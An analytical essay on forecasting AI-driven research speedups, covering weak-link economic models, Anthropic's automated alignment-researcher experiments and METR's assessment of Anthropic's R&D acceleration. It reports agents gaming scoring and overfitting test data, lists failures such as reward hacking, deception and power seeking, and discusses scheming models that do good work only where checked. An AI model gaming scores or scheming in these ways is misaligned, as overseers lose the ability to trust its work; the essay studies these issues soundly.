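A company that can run 10,000 copies of an AI system can supply 240 person-years of work in about nine days. If 20 people spent 12 years finding the invented field's concepts, that is as much work as the whole stage took. But the copies could not have finished the stage in nine days if each step depended on the one before. Clausius could not look for a quantity to express his assumption about heat until he had given up the idea that heat is conserved. Extra copies can search more widely for the next step, but they can't work on a step that nobody can state yet. Faster reasoning does reduce the time that dependent steps take, so a forecaster should treat the speed of each AI system separately from the number of copies.

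Large teams also have to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and 100 people form 4,950. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project can make it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. It assumes that a person has to think through the novel part of any task, so extra agents speed up only the routine part. People can use the agents to do more routine work in the same time, but they don't reach new ideas sooner. The paper's simulations cannot test this assumption because they build it in. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against it.

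### Elasticity of substitution

The stage formula takes the amount of each kind of work as fixed, but researchers can sometimes substitute one kind for another, as when a chemist simulates a reaction instead of running it. Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which people shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent.

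A standard formula for two equally important inputs, A and B, is

output = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(½/A + ½/B). Start with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1. Ten times as much A raises output to 1.82, and unlimited A raises it only to 2, because B is still scarce.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. The last column applies the same formula to the invented field, assuming that experiments and concepts, which used to take 56 per cent of the time, now take none and that nothing else changes.

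| Elasticity | Most that output can multiply, if the unlimited input has half the weight | The same, if it has 56 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The 2.3 in the table is 50 divided by 22, the same answer the stage formula gives. Stages in strict sequence behave exactly like inputs with an elasticity of 0.5, so a forecaster who uses the stage formula is assuming that value. A forecaster who thinks researchers can work around a slow stage should use a higher one.

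Agrawal and colleagues model scientific productivity as a product of one term per stage, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Multiplying the invented field's four speedups in the same way would give a 96-fold gain and a mature field in about six months. That would misuse their model, because its terms measure how productive teams and tests are, not how long stages last, and they warn that a bottleneck in any stage can lower output. But the gap between 17 years and six months comes entirely from how the speedups combine, which nobody appears to have measured for a young science.

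### Weak-link models

Economists call a model with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 a weak-link model, because the scarcest task limits the total. In Benjamin Jones's weak-link model of research (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

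*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, applies the same idea to the whole economy, using an elasticity of 0.3. On their figures, software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 2 per cent. Infinitely productive AI in all the cognitive work people could do from a computer, about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18 per cent.

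Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the country's productivity growth since then would have been at least 87 per cent lower. Most of the gain therefore came from automating more tasks. If research works the same way, a modest speedup in reaching agreement may help a field more than another large one in experiments. The estimate is rough because they had ChatGPT judge which tasks firms had automated in each decade, a step they call heroic.

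Their model's forecast depends heavily on whether some tasks always need a person. If 5 per cent do, automating the rest multiplies output about 3.6 times, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually do everything and improve as fast as computers have, growth becomes explosive before 2060. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, and that the large gains will come only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

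The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of this but expects automation much sooner and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The dispute is mainly about how long the last weak links will remain.

Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, all of which must be done, and new inventions only provide better ways of doing them. But researchers can sometimes skip a task. For example, a biologist who needs a protein's shape can now often use AlphaFold's prediction instead of growing a crystal. A weak-link model that still includes the skipped task will underestimate the gain.

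### More code and slightly more software

Software allows a direct test because developers leave a record of each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used them.

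With all the tools together, developers changed about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, which are versions packaged for people to install. This comparison slightly overstates the gap between commits and releases, because the commit figure includes code written by autonomous agents and the release figure doesn't. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

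To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues modelled software as a chain of stages, where people combine each stage's output with their own effort to produce the next. They fitted the model to the earliest tools, which only suggested code as the developer typed, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25. At that value, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent if nothing else improved, close to the 10 per cent they observed.

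Later tools that could edit files and run tests raised releases by a further 20 per cent. In this model, even unlimited code could not have produced that increase by itself, so AI had evidently begun to help with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as this continues. They measured results about half a year after adoption, when some of the extra code may not yet have reached a release.

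Total use of each month's new iPhone apps also did not rise, even though the number released grew from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The share that got fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no time to find them. The second explanation would worry scientists more, because readers' attention also limits how fast a field can agree.

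The 0.25 value is for software, not science. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised, and the developers they studied chose whether to adopt AI. But AI is most advanced in software, so their results make it hard to assume that a large speedup in one stage carries through to the end.

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben argues that if AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, four things would limit science: choosing which questions to pursue, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having an institution take responsibility for decisions. He imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but there is only enough instrument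 time for two.

DeBardeleben argues that some checks need a measurement nobody has made, and that reasoning can't supply the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. This is his reply to the objection that choosing and checking are also reasoning, so AI should make them easy too.

His reply works better for some of the four than for others. Access to instruments stays scarce, and so does authority, because people have to grant it. But choosing which materials to test is mostly prediction, and better prediction saves instrument time. If each material has a 10 per cent chance of working and the instruments can test two per round, finding one that works takes about 5.3 rounds on average. If AI picks materials with a 30 per cent chance, it takes about 2.0 rounds, so the search is about 2.7 times as fast even though each measurement takes as long as before.

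DeBardeleben makes an exception for fields whose work can be done entirely on a computer. Most alignment experiments can be done this way, but the field's conclusions can't be reached by computation alone. Nobody has measured whether a method works on a system that hasn't been built, and someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether to release that system.

### When to rescale the base rate and when to drop it

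A forecaster can rescale a historical base rate if the new field must go through roughly the same stages as the old ones, and if the evidence puts bounds on how much AI speeds up at least the slowest of them. For example, if past fields took 30 to 80 years and the combined speedup is between 2 and 5, the new field should take 6 to 40 years.

The base rate is useful even when most of the speedups are unknown. If researchers took ten years to reach agreement and AI at most doubles that pace, the field needs at least five years, however fast the other stages become. Anyone who expects it to mature in two years has to explain why researchers would agree faster than that, and impressive results from experiments or proofs don't explain it.

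In alignment research, instruments and experiments are mostly software. If both speed up 20 times in the invented field, while concepts still speed up 3 times and agreement 2 times, the total is 10.4 years, nine of them spent on concepts and agreement. If AI also learned to invent concepts 20 times faster, and a few hundred people could agree ten times faster than a whole discipline, the total would be three years. The durations are invented, so neither total is a forecast, but the difference between them depends on the speedups for concepts and agreement, which are the hardest to measure.

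The historical base rate is invalid if nobody can put a limit on any of the speedups. It also fails when a new field has a stage that past fields lacked, such as alignment's wait for developers to build more capable systems. A forecaster has to estimate the length of that wait from the pace of capabilities research.

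## What AI assistance has done for alignment research so far

Anthropic published two experiments in 2026 that measure what AI agents can do in alignment research. It calls the agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) because they propose, run and revise experiments by themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's own Claude models, so the company has a commercial interest in the results, but it has released the code for both experiments so that others can repeat them.

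### Training a strong model with a weak one

If AI systems become more capable than people, their trainers will sometimes reward a wrong answer without noticing. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. They train a larger language model on a smaller model's labels, including the mistaken ones, and measure how much the larger model outperforms the smaller one.

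In April Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The student model was about eight times the size of its teacher, and its main task was to tell which of two chat replies was better. They scored each training method by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

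The best possible score is the one the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and a correctly trained student 80 per cent, a student trained on the teacher's labels that reaches 75 per cent has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and could send its predictions to a server that returned a score.

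This comparison isn't enough to calculate a speedup, because the two researchers never reached 0.97 and nobody knows how long they would have needed. The researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also check their score as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend trying such methods on entirely new data.

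Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, checking maths answers and checking computer code. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but left the student worse than its teacher on code. This second method relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code than for maths.

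A trial on a commercial model went worse. The researchers picked a method that had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates when the teacher's label is likely to be wrong and corrects the label before training. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method raised the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report lists another that scored 0.93, so nobody has shown whether the highest-scoring method would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's own preferences was too crude, but they also think agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on.

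People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. This somewhat supports DeBardeleben's worry that many AI proposals might share one mistaken assumption, although here a sentence or two of human guidance was enough to get the agents to explore different ideas.

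### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The August experiment was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train a small open model out of each of ten common kinds of misbehavior. They measured each kind with three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one that the training closed.

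The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third scores 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary average. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

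Before the search, four agents surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel on the failure, repeating the same cycle:

1. An agent reads the survey and the leaderboard of earlier results, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any result, so it can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Another AI model reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
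4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the result and disqualifies it if the model has clearly got worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.
6. The score goes on the leaderboard and the agent starts again.

The search ended after 48 hours or when the scores stopped improving. For most failures the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods.

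| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
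| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every failure, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these hidden benchmarks were similar to the visible ones, such as the one for power seeking, which used new games from the same collection. A harder test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents situations that might bring out the bad behaviour and another, the judge, grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, and the methods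 still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the auditor and the judge were also Claude models, so they might miss some of the same problems as the agents.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures, and Chen's team implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

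The human researchers were at a large disadvantage because they could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is also hard to do well under the scoring rule with a single blind attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

The agents' lead over people on deception depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the agents' figure is for their best methods, averaged over several runs, while the human figure is the average for six people's ideas. It also reports that the agents' best method was 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

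Even if the result is taken at face value, the agents save more money than time, since 6.4 hours is not much less than eight. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents cost about $130 for 6.4 hours. One researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs up to $1,200 for eight hours. Neither figure includes the cost of the processors. A laboratory could therefore afford to try many more ideas, but this comparison doesn't show that it would reach a given result many times sooner.

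Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could improve the agents' search. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. But all the runs began with the same survey of human research. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing that survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Almost all the methods for sycophancy (98 per cent) were versions of one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers, so the agents were mostly refining what people had already found.

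Another trial came closer to commercial training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The model trained on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is a better sign for production use than the April trial, but the agent was optimising for Petri, so the audit was not an independent test, and it covered only the ten failures.

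Agents sometimes gamed the scoring in both experiments. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post from the Arcadia Impact alignment team, describes another agent that did the same, and the researcher missed it at first.

### The narrower title

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) announced the August results on the 28th. The paper is now titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues don't explain the change, but it fits one of the paper's listed limitations, that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

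The abstract is also more cautious now. It describes the human methods as "one-shot" and says the agents' methods "largely" preserve general ability, where the original said they preserved it. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The automatic check passed these methods because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A developer might not accept that loss in a product.

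### Why a score makes the difference

The agents in both experiments could check within hours, without asking anyone, whether an idea had worked. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because the problem has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not so neat.

When methods are easy to assess, an agent can make up for weak judgement by trying many of them. The August agents produced about 1,600 methods, which would have taken a person 40 working weeks to assess at an hour each. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the same model worked without a score and dropped its most ambitious ideas after weak tests. This tendency matters less when a leaderboard shows which ideas to pursue.

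The score depended on a lot of human work. In April, researchers could calculate a PGR only because they had the correct labels, and nobody will have those for questions that only a more capable system can answer. In August, other researchers had already decided what counts as deception and written benchmarks for it, and Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also found that agents working towards only one benchmark did not produce methods that generalised, so choosing several different benchmarks was part of the reason the experiment succeeded.

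Even people who know the subject can choose a poor measure. In one of the Arcadia Impact runs, the agents immediately reached the top of the scale, which the researchers had not intended. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

### Carlsmith on research that is hard to evaluate

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, treats evaluation as one of the main obstacles to automation. The goal it considers is what the AI researcher Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers with such a system could do at least as well as they would have with human labour alone, and much faster.

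Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it. Researchers can check empirical work with experiments and some theoretical work with formal proofs. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research. An example might be an argument that a certain kind of training will produce honest systems even when they are far more capable than any that exist. No experiment can test that claim directly today, and experts may not notice if it is wrong.

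*Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using the checkable work to make the rest easier to check. In this proposal, automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on ways of evaluating research. Some methods judge the finished work, for example by having AI systems help people find its flaws. Others judge how the AI produced it, for example by studying how training on questions with known answers affects a model's behaviour on other questions. If such methods proved dependable, people could use them to supervise AI systems doing conceptual research.

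The April experiment is a small part of this plan. Anthropic hopes that a better way to train strong models with weak supervisors would also teach agents to judge vaguer tasks, such as whether a research project is well designed. That would require methods that work across subjects, but the agents' best method recovered only about half the gap on code.

Carlsmith also considers scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Further experiments might reveal the mistakes of an honest but unreliable model, but a scheming model could do good work where it expected a check and poor work elsewhere. Its good record on checkable tasks would therefore be weaker evidence about its other work. For this reason, he thinks developers need ways to prevent or detect scheming as well as ways to evaluate research.

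A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that ordinary empirical science already depends on conceptual work. For example, a scientist has to notice when an instrument isn't measuring what everyone thinks it measures. If so, training on experimental results alone won't produce a good empirical researcher unless it happens to teach conceptual skill too. The reader adds that companies will have a commercial reason to teach that skill, because all their research needs it.

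This objection makes Carlsmith's plan harder to carry out, because he relies on automated researchers to test evaluation methods, and that work needs this sort of judgement. The agents in the two Anthropic experiments didn't have to show such judgement, because people had chosen what to measure. The objection doesn't undermine Carlsmith's definition, which depends on how people can check research and not on the kind of thinking it takes.

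### Three kinds of work to automate

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides this work by purpose. Empirical alignment research involves designing and running experiments for a given notion of alignment. Conceptual alignment research involves improving that notion, along with ideas about how to achieve and measure it. Direct alignment work involves making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

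He classifies benchmark design as conceptual research, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments and often find it the hardest part. By that classification, the April experiment automated empirical research, and the August one combined empirical research with direct work, most clearly when Claude Sonnet 5 trained the early version of Opus 4.8. Humans did the conceptual work in both experiments.

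Cotton-Barratt thinks agents will soon be able to do much of empirical alignment research, because it needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. He therefore sees little need to speed up that automation and would rather people work on what complements it, especially better metrics for the agents to optimize. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress, but he thinks automating it well would more or less solve the alignment problem, since the same systems could then help with the other kinds of alignment research.

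Cotton-Barratt also warns that good experimental results could mislead. Developers might be better at reasoning about which training leads to an aligned system than at measuring alignment, in which case agents that optimised the best available measure could produce a worse system than people who followed their best judgement. The early version of Opus 4.8 reached 65 per cent on its audit with 2,400 examples, but nobody knows how much of the remaining alignment training does something the audit can't detect. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks.

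### Errors that people would not catch

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automated researchers could mislead developers without intending to. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and which people judge unreliably. The most important of these is the overall safety assessment, which combines all the available research into a judgement about whether a system is safe.

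People already make mistakes in such assessments, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to do worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises their reasons. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. The agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and their solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. Because agents share training data and often the same weights (the numbers that define a model), they may also all make the same mistake.

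Shared mistakes can make combined evidence much weaker than it appears. Suppose five studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about 0.03 per cent of the time. But if one flaw in twenty falls into a blind spot that all five share, they all miss it at least 5 per cent of the time, even though each study's own chance of missing it is still 20 per cent. Assuming independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 150. These invented numbers illustrate the point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the forum summary of the paper, that an overall assessment can be wrong even if no individual piece of evidence is.

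Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Bowkis and colleagues worry that failures in use may come too late to correct such errors, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system. They conclude that developers have to train agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. The main candidate methods are oversight that helps people judge work beyond their own ability, and training on checkable tasks in the hope that good behaviour carries over to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues think both face new difficulties when the task is alignment research.

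One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* at LessWrong compares the problem with automating aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers had checked that the autopilot met its specification, but that was the wrong thing to check, because aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot did exactly what was specified. Researchers from outside engineering, who studied how pilots use machines, supplied concepts such as mode confusion, in which the crew misunderstand what the autopilot is doing.

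Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues as a reason for choosing tasks with benchmarks, which avoid relying on fallible human judgement about whether a fix works. Their results therefore don't contradict the warning. A developer could use agents to reduce ten known failures and still be wrong about whether the model is safe, because safety also depends on failures that nobody has a benchmark for.

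### How much of the field's maturation this reaches

The agents sped up the cycle of proposing, running and revising training methods for problems that already had a measure. This cycle is part of a field's experimental stage. In the previous section's invented field, which takes 50 years to mature, that stage lasts 16 years. If half of those 16 years were spent on this kind of work and agents did it 20 times faster, the field would take 42.4 years, a speedup of less than 1.2. Alignment research may contain more or less of this work, but the experiments with agents give no evidence that they can shorten the stages in which researchers develop concepts and reach agreement.

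The gain could also shrink as the failures become harder to observe. Each method in the August study took half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues expect that some failures will appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to see them reliably. If one experiment took two days, five agents would finish five in the time that the August agents tried more than 150. More processors would help but would cost more money.

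Agents might take over some of the work of deciding what to measure. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that a model would find hard to recognise as a test. They also suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from the record of earlier generations. Agents that did both well would be doing work that Cotton-Barratt calls conceptual, though people would still need to recognise the first examples as failures.

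## What AI assistance has done for capabilities research so far

Alignment researchers can measure what AI does for a single experiment, but they have no score for the progress of their whole field. Capabilities researchers can score part of their field's progress by running each new model on the same benchmarks, and anyone who can see the scores can check whether models are improving faster than before. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether this was happening at Anthropic.

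### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

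METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project hold this view, but the team still has disagreements.

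The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier because it includes new, unreleased models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace.

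Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its doubled pace overstates the acceleration of the field.

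The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different argument. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. She adds that the benchmark scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic did not redact, and were not the main reason for METR's conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he tested it on public data, but the test convinced him.

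### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted.

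The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in pace, so it implies less than a twofold speedup. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.1 at the ends of METR's range. Researchers already had some AI help before October 2025, so the full speedup compared with no AI would be somewhat larger.

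Individual employees report far larger gains. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The individual and company figures could still be compatible. If AI sped up 55 per cent of the company's work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the company's work overall would go about twice as fast.

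Employees told METR that most of the gain comes from AI helping people, and that fully autonomous contributions may play a larger role soon. One researcher said that colleagues make discoveries because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The alignment agents did something similar with a leaderboard, but here people still do much of the choosing.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR adds that much of the redacted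 evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them.

Anthropic also has an interest in where the number falls. It plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by a threshold it set itself, the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. In August it published a document saying that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private figures, METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator.

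METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, although it agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Rodriguez says that Anthropic has since stated in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic may want to look fast to sell shares but slightly slower because of its safety threshold, so its incentives don't clearly bias the claim in one direction.

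### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its research and development that Claude leads under only high-level human supervision. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

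The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If that 26 per cent used to take the same share of the time, and Claude now did it instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of METR's doubling would then have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead, which is what employees told METR. The index also can't show whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that delay the next model.

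Counts of code have a similar weakness. The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found a much larger rise in code than in releases, so his assumption may be far too generous.

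OpenAI counts the days of agent work it uses for each day of human work. Like the person-years in the LessWrong estimates, this measures labour input. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a better training method. It is also unclear how much human work a day of agent work replaces. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

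Surveys address value more directly, but their answers are hard to trust. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents judged that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Also in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

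None of these measures covers the choice of what to work on. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lags far behind them in choosing goals. So far, AI has sped up much the same part of capabilities research and alignment research, carrying out experiments rather than choosing goals.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

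Better AI systems help build their successors, which may then help even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this feedback can keep speeding up progress without more staff or computers. Two of its nine authors work at METR, but the paper came out in September, before METR finished its investigation.

In one theoretical model of AI progress, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, reducing the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. Greater efficiency produces more capable AI, which helps researchers find the next improvement. But improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress accelerates by itself only if the help from AI grows faster than the difficulty.

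Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from the gains AI engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

In a simplified example, a company's staff and computers stay the same, its models gain one point in the first month, and its pace is proportional to its research productivity. The threshold is then a 15 per cent productivity gain per point, which exactly offsets the growing difficulty.

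| Productivity gain from each point | Time needed for one point, ten points later |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months |
| 9% | 1.7 months |
| 15% | 1 month |
| 20% | 0.7 months |

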